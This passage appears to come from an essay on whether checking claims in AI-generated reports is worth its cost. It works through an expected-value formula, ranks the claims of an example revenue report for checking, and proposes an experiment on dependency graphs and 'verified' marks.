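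Across the three benchmarks, the agent solved 21 more of the 149 tasks with the verifier than without it. If every task took ten times as long with the verifier, each additional success took as much extra time as about 64 runs without it. That could be worthwhile for a security flaw in a bank's software but wasteful for a routine script.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making if it is likely to save more than it costs:

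p × L × d > k

Here p is the probability that the claim is wrong, L is the loss from relying on a wrong claim, d is the share of wrong claims that the check catches, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose checking a citation takes five minutes of a reader's time, worth $5. If the claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and the check catches 70% of errors, the expected saving is 7% of the loss. The check is worth making if an error would cost more than about $71. False alarms raise that figure, especially when nearly all the claims are true.

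A reader who is only curious loses almost nothing by believing a false claim, so ignoring the sources can be sensible. But suppose the same error would cost 1,000 readers $1 each. None of them would spend $5 checking the claim to save an expected 7 cents, even though a single check would save them an expected $70 in total if they could all see the result.

This is the best argument for storing a status with each claim. It also weakens the critics' complaint, because a shared check saves effort only if most readers don't repeat it. Relying on the mark does harm when the mark covers less than readers think, for example when "verified" means only that a quotation exists.

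The graph also has to make up for the time spent building it. If an author spends two hours on a blueprint and it saves each person who checks the work ten minutes, it saves time overall only if more than 12 people check. If only 1% of readers check anything, the work needs more than 1,200 readers. An important paper or a widely used dataset might have that many, but most reports inside a company would not. A graph for one of those reports is worthwhile only if it takes almost no time to build or it prevents expensive mistakes.

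### Which claims to check first

An error in one claim can spread to the claims that depend on it, so the loss L should include those claims too. The next table applies the formula to the revenue report, using invented figures and assuming a loss of $100 for each affected claim. Each claim's chance of error covers only errors that start at that claim.

| Claim | Chance of error | Claims affected | Errors caught | Minutes to check | Expected saving per minute |
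|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (revenue) | 3% | 4 | 50% | 5 | $1.20 |
| C2 (revenue growth) | 1% | 3 | 100% | 1 | $3.00 |
| C3 (price rise) | 20% | 3 | 80% | 5 | $9.60 |
| C4 (volume growth) | 5% | 2 | 40% | 5 | $0.80 |
| C5 (main cause) | 20% | 1 | 40% | 20 | $0.40 |

If a minute of the reader's time is worth $1, only the first three checks save more than they cost. C3 and C5 are equally likely to be wrong, but a minute spent on C3 saves 24 times as much, because C3 is quicker to check, its check catches more errors, and an error in it would affect three claims instead of one. Checking C5 first could also waste effort, because if C3 then turned out to be false, someone would have to reassess C5 with new figures.

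Other things being equal, the claims that support the most others should therefore come first. But other things are often not equal. For example, C1 supports more claims than C3 but is much less likely to be wrong. The count of supported claims should also leave out any that have enough support from elsewhere.

If the reader plans to act on C5 and an error there would cost $1,000, all five checks are worth their cost. C3 still comes first, because C5 depends on it. The figures overstate the savings somewhat, since an affected claim may still be true.

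### The same report with and without its graph

Ma suggests comparing how many errors reviewers find in papers and in the corresponding blueprints. A version of that experiment could settle much of this dispute. The organisers would take several AI-generated reports, establish which claims are true, and plant errors in a few of them. They would then randomly give each reader one of four versions:

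- the prose with ordinary citations
- the prose with a graph that shows dependencies and evidence but no statuses
- the same graph with statuses
- the prose with statuses but no graph

Comparing these versions would separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the marks. The planted errors should include false claims marked "verified", false claims with no mark, and an omission such as the July product launch. Only about one claim in ten should be false, so that readers can't do well by rejecting everything. Each reader should also make a decision based on the report and be paid for getting it right.

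The organisers would measure how many planted errors readers found, how many true claims they rejected, and how long they took. The time taken would provide a measure of audit effort, which Rasheed and colleagues defined but did not measure. The organisers should also count the time and money spent building the graph. If each reader judged one planted error, detecting a rise in the share found from 50% to 60% would take about 390 readers per version.

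Supporters would be right if readers with the full graph found more errors in the same time, even when the count includes errors in claims marked "verified". If the graph helped but the marks made readers miss more errors, designers should keep the evidence and replace "verified" with a statement of what the check covered, such as "quotation found in source". If readers did no better with the graph, with or without the marks, it might still be useful to auditors and software, but its builders could no longer justify the effort by saying that it helps ordinary readers.
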